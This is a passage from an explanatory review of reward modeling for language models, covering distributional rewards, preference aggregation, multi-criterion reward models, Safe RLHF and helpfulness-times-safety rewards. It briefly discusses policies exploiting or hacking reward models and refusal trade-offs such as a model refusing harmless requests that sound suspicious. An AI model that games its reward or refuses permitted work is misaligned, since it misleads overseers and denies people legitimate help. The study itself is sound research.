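Comparisons can reveal a response's spread because a divisive response has similar win rates against strong and weak rivals. In the example with three answers, A wins 60% of its comparisons with both B and C, although B always beats C. No set of single scores fits these win rates, but a wide spread for A and narrow spreads for B and C fit them almost perfectly. The method treats the two values in a comparison as independent, even though the same annotator judges both responses by the same criterion.

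The spreads also provide a measure of how much hidden context a dataset contains. The explained variance is

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(\mu)}{\text{Var}(\mu) + \text{average of } s^2}$$

If the responses' means vary as much as the values around a typical mean, $r^2$ is 0.5. The version with a mean and a variance gave 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together. The version with ten values gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Pooling the data lowered $r^2$ in both versions, so the method did detect the mixture. But the two versions' results for the same data differ so much that a single $r^2$ means little without another to compare it with.

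Risk-averse scoring uses the spread to avoid responses that do badly on one of the criteria. It replaces the mean with the 1st percentile of the reward distribution, which is $\mu - 2.33s$ for a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. Suppose an unsafe answer has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The unsafe answer has the higher mean, but its risk-averse score is −1.33, while the refusal's is 0.03.

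With ten possible values, this lowered the share of unsafe preferences from 32.1% to 13.4% without affecting helpfulness accuracy. Even with only 187 pairs, 13.4% is clearly better than the 25.1% for a single score. The other version's improvement over the single score, to 20.3%, could be chance. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only reward models, so a policy trained on these scores might still learn to exploit them.

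Risk aversion worked here because the responses with conflicting labels were often the dangerous ones. On a question about politics or religion, the same rule would penalise whatever some group dislikes, even if it is harmless. Developers who know which criterion each label used can address harm more directly by keeping helpfulness and harmlessness separate and limiting harm explicitly.

### Do people's ratings really split into camps?

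A normal distribution has one peak, so it can't represent a response that half the annotators rate highly and the other half rate poorly. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) looked at responses that several people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The ratings spanned at least two points for 43% of the responses, and 24% had both low and high ratings. People agreed much more on harmlessness, where their judgements in another dataset were fully consistent in 87% of cases.

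Wang and colleagues replaced a reward model's output layer with a small diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images by gradually removing noise. The diffusion model turns random numbers into a reward that depends on the prompt and the response. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 rewards, which can form any number of clusters.

The clusters partly correspond to human disagreement. The predicted rewards for helpfulness had more than one peak for 63% of the responses that received both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings were at most a point apart, so the model often predicted a split where people agreed. On helpfulness, the model matched the spread of people's ratings better than a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every response. On correctness, the baseline was closer by two of the three measures.

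The spread was most useful for deciding when not to trust the reward model. On one benchmark, leaving out the 30% of decisions where the predicted rewards overlapped most raised accuracy by 4.6 to 7.3 percentage points. A model that predicts single scores can also skip close calls, so some of this gain probably doesn't require a distribution. When the model had to choose every time, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean raised accuracy by less than 0.4 points. This effect was much smaller than in the experiment on pooled criteria, where the researchers had built in the disagreement themselves.

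When used to produce ordinary rewards, the diffusion version averaged 66.2% across the benchmarks, compared with 62.3% for a model trained on the same data to output single scores. The reward model whose network it reused had already reached 64.3%. A policy trained with the diffusion version also did slightly better on two chat benchmarks.

Reinforcement learning still needs one number for each response, so developers must choose the mean, a cautious quantile or another summary. Predicting a distribution lets them choose after training the reward model, when they can see where people disagree.

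### Can a reward go against everyone?

If everyone ranks $a$ above $b$, a scorer that can give each response any score will also rank $a$ above $b$. This is because $a$ wins every comparison with $b$ and does at least as well as $b$ against any third response, so $a$ has the higher Borda count.

Reward models' scores are more constrained than that. A linear reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, like the score from a reward model's output layer. In a small example, each unit of accuracy adds one point of value for every annotator. Each unit of detail adds one point for 60% of annotators and subtracts one for the other 40%.

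| Response | Detail | Accuracy | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| F | 3 | 1 | 0.54 |

In every pair, 60% of annotators prefer the more detailed response, so the fitted rewards are evenly spaced. The only linear reward that produces these values gives detail a weight of +0.27 and accuracy a weight of −0.27. A new response as detailed as F but with an accuracy of 2 would get a reward of 0.27, half of F's, even though every annotator would prefer it to F.

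The weight on accuracy is negative because the vote is 60 to 40 whether two responses differ by one unit of detail or by three. A weight on detail alone would predict too large a majority for F, and penalising accuracy corrects for that. Adding comparisons between responses that differ only in accuracy would probably correct the weight in this example.

More comparisons don't always help. Ge and colleagues (2024) proved a stronger result, described in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026). Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, or any of a wide class of other losses, can produce a linear reward that reverses a unanimous preference, even when annotators have ranked all the responses and each annotator's ranking fits a linear reward. Nasipuri and colleagues found a wrong value in the proof but say that correcting it leaves the result intact.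 According to them, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) showed that rewards built from polynomials of limited degree can fail in the same way, although suitably balanced comparisons prevent violations of unanimity.

Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often this happens using rankings from groups of five people. Each person had ranked four statements written by a language model on a topic the group was discussing. The researchers turned each statement into 768 fixed features and fitted linear rewards to 500 groups at a time. The Bradley-Terry reward reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. Their own method, which directly penalises reversals, reversed 0.4% and 1.7% respectively.

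So there were linear rewards that matched nearly all of these preferences, but Bradley-Terry training didn't find them. However, the researchers calculated the percentages on the same rankings they used for fitting, so the percentages don't show which reward would do better on new statements. Most developers train the whole network, which can change the features as well as the weights. Reversals of unanimous preferences have been proven possible, but how common they are in large reward models is unknown.

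### Separating what people share from what they don't

If a dataset records who made each judgement, the annotator's identity need not stay hidden. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each person's reward into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation:

$$r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)^\top V (\bar{w} + \delta_u)$$

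Here $e(x, y)$ is the hidden state of an existing reward model, and the columns of $V$ are a few directions in it that might matter to people. The weights $\bar{w}$ are the same for everyone, and $\delta_u$ is specific to user $u$. Weights can be negative, so the same quality can raise the reward for one user and lower it for another. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero leaves only the shared reward, and the drop in accuracy measures how much the personal parts contribute.

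On PRISM and Community Alignment, the personal parts of the reward contributed nothing measurable. Removing them changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points for 200 Community Alignment annotators, who had a median of 225 comparisons each. The shared part alone predicted choices about three points better than the original reward model. For new users, fitting a personal part to five comparisons lowered accuracy by about one point compared with using the shared reward.

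The method can detect personal preferences when they are strong enough. Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users with conflicting tastes. Personal rewards predicted these users' choices 91% of the time, compared with 52% for a single shared reward. When they also planted opposing preferences in PRISM's hidden states, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

People may want different things even though the method failed on real data. Movva and colleagues found a minority in Community Alignment who preferred paragraphs to lists, but differences like this may be too weak or too rare to improve predictions much. The hidden states also came from a reward model trained to give everyone the same scores, and that training may have discarded some of what distinguishes people. Even among the artificial users, the method matched only about half of them to their own reward.

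Kang (2026) points out in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* that other studies of personalised rewards have mixed results. Kang proves that such methods learn efficiently only if users are diverse enough that their preferences together cover every direction in the hidden features that could change which response is best. If no user in the data cares about a feature, the model can't learn to represent it from the comparisons, and it will perform badly for the first user who does care about it.

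### Is some aggregation unavoidable?

A defender of ordinary RLHF can reply that a policy serving everyone has to settle disagreements somehow. If 60% of people want answer A and 40% want answer B, the policy can write A, write B or alternate, and each choice disappoints someone. Halpern and colleagues argue that when annotators disagree, fitting a reward involves combining their preferences as well as estimation. On this view, the Borda theorem describes how RLHF settles disagreements that any method would have to settle.

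This is a good reply to anyone who objects to aggregation itself. The usual alternatives also have problems, since averages need a common scale for everyone's values and majority votes ignore how much is at stake for the minority. But the reply doesn't justify using the Borda count. Developers mostly got that rule as a side effect of choosing a convenient loss function, and it can give results they would reject if they saw them, as in the medicine example.

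Developers can postpone the choice of voting rule by training a model to predict what share of people would prefer each response in a pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that both the Borda count and the Copeland rule can be calculated from these predictions. A developer could compare the winners under each rule before training a policy, and examine the prompts where the winners differ.

A single policy can also give different people different answers. The college chatbot could ask about a student's finances, or read about them earlier in the conversation, and mention Pell Grants to those who qualify. The hidden context then becomes part of the prompt. This works less well when a request could harm other people, because their interests matter too and the user's preferences don't reflect those interests.

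The problem is easier to fix when the hidden context is a criterion. HH-RLHF's annotators knew whether they were judging helpfulness or harm, so recording this in one extra column of the dataset is enough to fit a separate score for each.

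## Do separate scores per criterion make better reward models?

Meta trained two separate reward models for its Llama 2 language model in 2023, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Annotators compared some responses for helpfulness and others for safety, because a response that does well on one criterion can do badly on the other. Each reward model was trained on one set of comparisons, and in Meta's tests each predicted people's choices best on its own criterion. But this approach requires the developer to train and run a large network for every criterion. Later designs get several scores from one network.

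### Three ways to build the scores

Llama 2's two reward models used the Bradley-Terry loss with a margin $m$, which was larger when the annotator had called the chosen response much better:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_k(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r_k(x, y_{\text{rejected}}) - m\big)$$

Here $k$ is either helpfulness or safety, and each $r_k$ is a network of its own.

The second design learns from ratings instead of comparisons. HelpSteer2, which Nvidia released in 2024, contains about 10,000 prompts with two responses each. Three to five people rated every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A single network turns the response into a hidden state $h$, and five output layers each predict one rating. Training minimises the squared error

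$$\sum_{k=1}^{5} \big(w_k \cdot h(x, y) - s_k\big)^2$$

where $s_k$ is the human rating. Adding a criterion to the model costs only one more output layer, although someone still has to collect the ratings.

Predicted ratings also have a fixed scale. A helpfulness of 3 means "mostly helpful" on any prompt, so a developer can throw out every answer below 3. Bradley-Terry scores have no such scale. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the best Bradley-Terry model's scores on one benchmark ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

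Five ratings still have to become one number before they can rank anything, and the best weights may depend on the request. The third design, ArmoRM (2024), learns the weights. As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes it, training has two stages. The first fits a model to ratings, as above. The second freezes that model and trains only a small extra network, the gate, which reads the prompt and gives each criterion a weight $g_k(x)$. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The final score is

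$$R(x, y) = \sum_k g_k(x)\, s_k(x, y)$$

where $s_k$ is now the predicted rating. The gate learns from ordinary preference comparisons through the loss $-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[R(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - R(x, y_{\text{rejected}})]\big)$, where $\beta$ is a scaling factor unrelated to the KL penalty.

Suppose one person asks which painkillers are safe to take together, and another asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list. Each gets an answer P that is fully correct but has no warnings, and an answer Q that is less complete and full of warnings. For simplicity, each answer gets the same ratings on both prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

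| | Correctness | Caution | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer P | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Answer Q | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Weights for the painkiller question | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Weights for the coding question | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

On the painkiller question, P scores $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.45$ and Q scores 0.79, so Q wins. On the coding question, P scores 0.78 and Q scores 0.56, so P wins. The scaling factor $\beta$ is needed because two weighted averages of ratings between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1, so without it the model could never predict a choice with more than 73% confidence. With $\beta$ at 10, the gap of 0.34 on the painkiller question lets the model predict Q with 97% confidence.

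An ordinary reward model can learn the same reversal, because it reads the prompt too. The gate's advantage is that a developer can inspect and change its weights. But the gate learned those weights from overall choices, so any flaws in those choices affect the weights too. LMArena's voters preferred unsafe answers to refusals, so a gate trained on their votes would probably learn to give safety little weight on the prompts where it matters.

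### Ratings against comparisons

Researchers had usually tested rating models and comparison models on different data, which made it hard to know which kind of judgement was better. Wang and colleagues had annotators both rate and compare the same responses. After rating the two HelpSteer2 responses to a prompt, each annotator had to choose one as slightly better, better or much better, with no option to call a tie.

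The researchers also tried a new way to use the strength of the preference. Llama 2's loss subtracts a margin inside the logistic function, while theirs multiplies the ordinary loss by a strength $m$ of 1, 2 or 3. Suppose an annotator calls a response much better ($m = 3$) and the model already scores it 5 points higher. The gradient that widens the gap between the scores is 0.007 under the ordinary loss, 0.02 under the multiplied loss and 0.12 under a loss with a margin of 3. Multiplying the loss by 3 only counts the pair three times, so it doesn't push for a wider gap as the margin does.

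All the models started from Llama 3.1 70B, and the test was RewardBench, with 2,985 pairs of responses.

| Training data | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five criteria | 92.4% |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, ordinary loss | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, loss with a margin | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with the multiplied loss | 93.7% |

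The best rating model and the best model trained only on comparisons perform too similarly to tell which is better. The test is also slightly uneven, because the rating models seem to have used the full HelpSteer2 data, while the comparison data left out about a third of the pairs. The researchers dropped these pairs because annotators disagreed or had no clear preference on average.

The first two rows, which bear most directly on separate scores, show that adding four criteria didn't improve on helpfulness alone, even though the five-criterion model had an unfair advantage. The researchers tried every combination of weights from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, about four million in all, and picked the one that did best on RewardBench itself. The 0.6-point gap could be chance, so the extra ratings may not have done any harm.

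Combining the two kinds of judgement helped a little. Amplifying the change that training on comparisons had made to the model raised accuracy further, to 94.1%. The resulting model, which gives a single score, ranked highest of more than 140 models on the leaderboard in October 2024.

Wang and colleagues then trained policies with this reward model. With PPO, the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 55.7% to 58.6%. With REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt, it rose to 85.0%. The reward model was the same in both cases, so its benchmark accuracy alone is not enough to predict how much a policy will improve. The main experiments did not include a policy trained on the five ratings, which might still have made a better reward despite their slightly lower accuracy.

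### What do the extra ratings add?

The result is weak partly because the ratings overlap. The HelpSteer2 paper reports a correlation above 0.9 between helpfulness and correctness, so less than a fifth of the variation in one rating is unexplained by the other. Part of that remainder must be noise, since annotators don't agree perfectly. Helpfulness has a correlation of about 0.5 with coherence and below 0.2 with complexity and verbosity.

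Complexity and verbosity therefore do contain separate information, but it has less to do with which response people prefer. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to explain their choices and used a language model to sort the explanations. Of these, 78% discussed helpfulness, 61% correctness, 30% coherence, 24% verbosity and 8% complexity. Correctness, the criterion mentioned most after helpfulness, is nearly the same as helpfulness in this data, while verbosity and complexity, the most distinct criteria, seldom decide a choice.

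The coherence ratings also gave a reward model little variation to learn from. They averaged 3.64 out of 4, so most responses were almost perfectly coherent.

Some of the overlap may come from the rating process, since an overall impression can influence separate ratings. The same people also gave the ratings and the comparisons in one sitting, which probably helps explain why the difference in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference. Even so, a comparison can pick up small differences that a five-step scale is too coarse to record. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them 45.5% of the time.

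The overlap also depends on the prompts. A wrong answer to an everyday question is rarely helpful, so helpfulness and correctness overlap. Helpfulness and safety conflict when someone asks for something dangerous, which is the case for which Meta built two reward models. HelpSteer2 can't test this case because Nvidia excluded unsafe content from it. The pooled HH-RLHF data can, and there a single score ranked the unsafe response higher far more often than a score trained only on harmlessness did.

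### Ratings as a way to train a single score

Separate ratings might still be useful during training even if nobody uses the separate scores afterwards. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one network on both kinds of data at once. It has one output layer for the overall score and another for the ratings, and the loss simply adds the two earlier ones:

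$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(w_S \cdot (h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}})\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}\,\big\|W_M h - s\big\|^2$$

The responses people rated need not be the ones they compared. Both output layers use the same hidden state, so what the network learns from the ratings can also improve the overall score, and what it learns from the comparisons can improve the scores per criterion.

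With Mistral 7B as the base model, 40,000 comparisons and the HelpSteer2 ratings, joint training improved both outputs on RewardBench compared with training each alone. Accuracy rose from 68.5% to 77.8% for the overall score and from 66.0% to 79.9% for the average of the predicted ratings. However, the joint model was trained on both datasets, while each separate model was trained on only one. Zhang and colleagues also prove that joint training should reduce error, but their proof relies mainly on extra labels adding information about the shared network, which extra comparisons would also do.

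A smaller experiment avoids this problem by deriving the comparisons from the ratings, so joint training adds no new judgements. It used a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and UltraFeedback's ratings. Joint training raised the accuracy of the overall score from 52.9% to 56.4%, and that of the average rating from 50.0% to 56.3%. This is better evidence for the method, but all of these reward models were poor, since guessing would get 50%.

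How the ratings are weighted seems to matter more. The 79.9% came from a plain average, in which verbosity and complexity count as much as correctness. Adding a gate like ArmoRM's to a model with the same base and training data raised accuracy to 89.0%. The researchers claim that this 7-billion-parameter model beat one ten times larger, but the difference is negligible, since the larger model scored 88.8% with fixed weights. An 8-billion-parameter version matched ArmoRM at 90.4% using 20,000 rated responses, compared with ArmoRM's 585,000.

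Zhang and colleagues trained policies with PPO on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and had GPT-4o compare their responses on 500 prompts. The policy trained on the joint model's overall score won 75.7% of the comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model, and lost 23.8%. That is a much larger effect than most in this field, but they trained without a KL penalty, so a sturdier reward model would probably help less in normal training.

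The winning policy was trained with only the single overall score as its reward, and in the researchers' other tests, adding the predicted ratings to that score made little difference. Training the network to predict the ratings seems to have helped because it had to learn about correctness and verbosity, which made its score harder to exploit. By contrast, averaging the scores of separately trained comparison and rating models did worse than the comparison model alone at picking the best of many answers, because the rating model was too weak.

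### Criteria that people name themselves

HelpSteer2's annotators had to use five criteria that Nvidia chose, whether or not those captured what was wrong with a response. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) let annotators choose their own criteria. They watched two videos of a robot doing the same task, wrote down what they cared about, such as speed or hygiene, and said which attempt was better on each criterion.

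The researchers give an example of why one overall choice can be hard. A robot is supposed to put toast on a plate with a spatula. In one attempt it uses its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. Annotators forced to choose may well disagree, and a reward model learns little from either choice.

One reward model handles all the criteria, because it receives the name of the criterion as text. For each criterion $\ell$ that an annotator named, the loss is

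$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\tau_{\text{better}} \mid \ell) - r(\tau_{\text{worse}} \mid \ell)\big)$$

where $\tau$ is an attempt. For the toast task, annotators made about 1,480 judgements on 295 pairs of videos, under 41 different labels. Since the model starts from one that already understands language, it can treat "speed" and "fast" as nearly the same criterion, which separate output layers could not.

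The policy learns to imitate all the recorded attempts, good and bad, with each attempt's scores written into the policy's instructions. It isn't trained to maximise a sum of these scores. To get good behaviour, the user asks for high scores. The comparison method trained a policy in the same way on a single overall preference, with roughly as many labels.

| Task (20 attempts per method) | One overall preference | Named criteria |
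|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 77% | 94% |
| Plate toast | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 30% | 55% |
| Put a cube in a chosen bowl | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 34% | 75% |

The cube task favours named criteria by design, because the robot has to use whichever of three bowls the user wants and an overall score can't specify which one. Without that task, the averages are still far apart, at 39% and 73%. The competing method also had the advantage of far more varied data on the toast task, where each of its 1,492 labels came from a different pair of videos.

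The gain can't all come from letting people choose the criteria, because the researchers had fixed them in advance for every real-world task except the toast task. It comes mostly from judging several things separately and passing the separate scores on to the policy. The advantage was less consistent in simulation. On a task of moving two objects into boxes, the policy succeeded 84% of the time with named criteria and 79% with overall preferences, a difference well within the margins of error. On another task, the training data had fast attempts only on the left peg and slow ones on both. The policy with separate scores learned to be fast on the right peg too, while the policy with one score did not.

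Labeling by named criteria was also about 1.85 times faster per label, since an annotator watches the two videos once and answers several questions. But with about five labels per pair, each pair would take roughly 2.7 times as long. For these robots, the extra labels were worth the added time.

Nobody has shown that the result carries over to language models. A chatbot's user could ask for high accuracy and moderate length in the same way, but the robots had only a handful of criteria per task, most of them visible on video. A wrong date in a chatbot's answer is much harder for people to notice than a robot dropping the toast.

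### Rewarding the right reasons

People can also explain a judgement in ordinary prose without scoring anything. Many recent reward models write a critique of two responses before picking one, and developers train them with reinforcement learning that rewards the right pick. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model choosing between two responses is often right by luck. It could prefer the second leap-year answer for being shorter, miss the false sentence about the pope, and still get the full reward.

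This is common. The researchers compared models' critiques with human ones from HelpSteer3, Nvidia's successor to HelpSteer2. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right response, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. For a smaller specialised reward model, the figure was 44%. Gemini itself judged whether the critiques made the same main points as the human ones. Gemini's judgements were correct in 92% of the 49 cases that the researchers had labelled by hand, so the figures are rough but probably not far off.

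To fix this, the researchers also reward the model for giving the right reasons. A wrong choice scores 0 and a right one scores 1, plus a bonus if the model's critique shares enough of its main points with the human critique. Most preference data has no human critiques, so the researchers train a second model to predict the bonus, using the data that does have them, and keep retraining it as the first model's critiques change.

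Without the bonus, a 7-billion-parameter model picked the right response 61.6% of the time, averaged over seven benchmarks. With the bonus, the average is 63.4%, although the figure printed in the paper is 64.8%. The bonus had a clearer effect on a policy. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with each reward model, and four judge models compared the answers on a harder version of Arena-Hard. The policy trained with the bonus won 52.3% of the time and lost 39.4%, and its answers were shorter. It came out ahead with every judge, by margins of 5 to 23 points.

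Written reasons did not help in an earlier attempt by the HelpSteer2-Preference team. A model trained to write out the annotators' explanations before choosing scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while one that wrote only the choice scored 90.0%. The later method rewards agreement on the main points instead of the exact wording, starts from models that had already learned to reason, and uses about 164,000 comparisons, up from fewer than 7,000. Any of these changes could explain the different results.

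### Do models with several scores lead the benchmarks?

The same January 2026 paper tested several older reward models side by side, which allows a rough comparison of designs.

| Model | Output | RewardBench 2 | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | Several scores, gated | 69.0% | 65.7% |
| URM, 8B | Several scores, gated | 80.0% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, 8B | One score | 79.1% | 68.7% |
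| INF-ORM, 70B | One score | 80.7% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5 as a judge | Written reasoning, then a choice | 83.4% | 74.6% |

URM and Skywork-Reward are the most informative pair because they are the same size and URM adds separate scores to an earlier version of the Skywork model. URM is a point ahead on RewardBench 2 and a point behind on average, so the separate scores made no clear difference to accuracy. GPT-5 leads both columns without any training as a specialised reward model, but it is much larger and costs more to run. The four reward models date from 2024, and newer ones could change the order.

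Small leads on these benchmarks may also have little to do with the reward model's design. Wang and colleagues compared their best model with a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model on the hardest chat questions in the original RewardBench. The two scored within 2.2 points of each other on the questions labelled by people, but Skywork led by 11 to 19 points on those labelled by GPT-4, probably because its training data included GPT-4's judgements.

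## How should separate scores be combined for training?

Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so separate scores are usually combined in a weighted sum. Wu and colleagues combined their scores for three kinds of error this way. ArmoRM also uses a weighted sum, with a gate that sets the weights according to the prompt. The rule is simple, but it can't select some reasonable compromises, whatever the weights.

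### What a weighted sum can't select

Three policies answer questions about household chemicals. Policy A always gives full details and scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. Policy B always refuses and scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness. Policy C gives general advice without the riskiest details and scores 0.45 on both. C is Pareto-optimal because A is less harmless and B is less helpful.

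If helpfulness has weight $w$ and harmlessness has weight $1 - w$, the weighted sums are $w$ for A, $1 - w$ for B and 0.45 for C. Either $w$ or $1 - w$ is at least 0.5, so C never has the highest sum. Bao and colleagues state more generally that a weighted sum can't recover policies in the parts of the Pareto front (the set of Pareto-optimal options) that curve inwards. The KL penalty doesn't help C much. With equal weights, $\beta = 0.05$ and a reference model that writes all three kinds of answer equally often, the optimal policy would write answers like C's about 16% of the time.

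However, a policy that randomly answers like A half the time and like B the other half averages 0.5 on both criteria, which is better than C. If only the averages matter, the developer has no reason to want C, and the weighted sum loses nothing. The limit matters if each response has to be acceptable by itself. Half of the random policy's answers are dangerous and the other half are useless, and refusing one person doesn't undo a dangerous answer to another.

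### Transforming the scores before adding them

A weighted sum gives an extra point on a criterion the same value however well the response already does on it. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, reduce the value of extra points once a response is good enough. They replace each score $r_k$ with

$$u_k(x, y) = \log \sigma\big(r_k(x, y) - r_k^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

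and add up the results. The reference value $r_k^{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a response that counts as good enough on criterion $k$ for that prompt. For harmlessness alone, they used the score of a stock reply such as "I can't answer that".

| Scores above or below the reference | Plain sum | Transformed scores | Sum of transformed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and −2 | 2 | −0.02 and −2.13 | −2.15 |
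| 1 and 1 | 2 | −0.31 and −0.31 | −0.63 |

The plain sums tie, but the transformed sums clearly favour the response that is good on both criteria.

The formula comes from a probability argument. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\sigma(r_k - r_k^{\text{ref}})$ is the probability that people prefer the response to the reference. Wang and colleagues treat this as the probability that the response is good. They want the policy to write what the starting model would write if it kept only its good responses. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying each response's original probability by its probability of being good. Maximising $u$ exactly with a KL penalty multiplies the original probability by $e^{u/\beta}$, so when $\beta$ is 1, $u$ must be the logarithm of the probability of being good.

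Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities. The first response in the table has a probability of $0.98 \times 0.12$, or 0.12, of being good on both criteria, and the second has $0.73 \times 0.73$, or 0.53. Multiplying is correct only if the judgements on the two criteria are independent for a given response. Hosking and colleagues' annotators violated this condition when they marked irrelevant responses down for factuality too.

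The transform also discourages reward hacking. Suppose people would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With raw scores and $\beta$ at 1, training increases the probability of the second relative to the first by a factor of about 10. With transformed scores, the factor is only 1.01. People would hardly notice the difference between two such responses, and a reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

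The developer still sets the trade-off, but by choosing the reference values. With a lower reference for harmlessness, responses count as harmless enough sooner, and training concentrates on helpfulness. The transform keeps a high score on one criterion from making up for a low score on another only when the high score is above its reference. Below the reference, the curve is nearly a straight line, so scores of −1 and −5 add up to −6.32 after the transform, almost the same as the −6.10 for −3 and −3.

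Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with separate reward models for the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF. They counted a response as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both criteria, according to a larger reward model that they hadn't used for training. The transformed rewards did better than the best of nine weighted sums at every distance from the starting model. This was true even close to the starting model, where there was little reward hacking, so the new way of combining scores probably did more than reduce reward hacking.

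This comparison favours the transform because it counts a response as a success only if it is good on both criteria, which is what the transform, unlike a weighted sum, aims for. The larger reward model was also trained on the same preference data as the smaller models, so it may share some of their mistakes.

### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A developer may find it easier to say how much harm is tolerable than how much helpfulness makes up for a given amount of harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$ for harmfulness, then maximised the average reward subject to a limit on the average cost.

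A limit needs a scale with a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry scores lack. Annotators therefore labelled each response safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, before ranking the responses on helpfulness and harmlessness. The cost model learned from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so that unsafe responses get a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost.

Training maximises $R - \lambda C$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the policy's average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Suppose an unsafe but helpful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. With $\lambda$ at 1, both get a total of 1. If the policy has been too harmful and $\lambda$ rises to 2, the unsafe answer gets −1 and the refusal gets 2.

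Dai and colleagues first limited the cost of every response, but that was too hard to guarantee, so they limited the average cost instead. If the limit is zero, nine responses with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of 9. Limiting the average also brings back the problem with policies A, B and C. If harmlessness must average at least 0.45, a policy that answers like A 55% of the time and like B 45% of the time meets the limit, and its average helpfulness of 0.55 is higher than C's. If every response had to score at least 0.45, A's answers would be ruled out, and C would win because it is more helpful than B.

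The experiment started from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. After three rounds of training, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of its responses harmful, down from 53.08%, and people also rated it much more helpful. Each round used new preference data, and the last two added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful responses, so the constraint can't account for all of the improvement.

Dai and colleagues also compared the learned multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one criterion at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than the learned multiplier, according to GPT-4. The learned multiplier's advantage is a little surprising. With $\lambda$ fixed, the method is a weighted sum, so if $\lambda$ settles at some value during training, a fixed weight at that value should in theory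 have the same optimum. Either it helps to vary the weight during training, or the seven weights didn't include the best one.

The case for separate labels is stronger. Annotators agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when another round of labelling asked for one overall preference between the same responses. Wu and colleagues had claimed such a difference. A policy trained on the overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

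Later methods changed the constraint or how it is enforced. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead of a learned multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one successor that requires the limit to hold with high confidence and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its own method leaves the model unchanged and trades off reward against cost during text generation.

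### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI used a product when it trained GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward of

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both between 0 and 1. Severe violations of OpenAI's content policy get a safety score of 0, and borderline ones get something in between. An answer can earn helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering safe alternatives and a clear explanation for a refusal.

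Earlier models learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues give two prompts that ask for the same details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the technical version and refused the more suspicious-sounding one. If training rewards the safety of the answer instead, a model can respond to both with general guidance.

The scores below are invented for four answers to a prompt of this kind.

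| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.10 |
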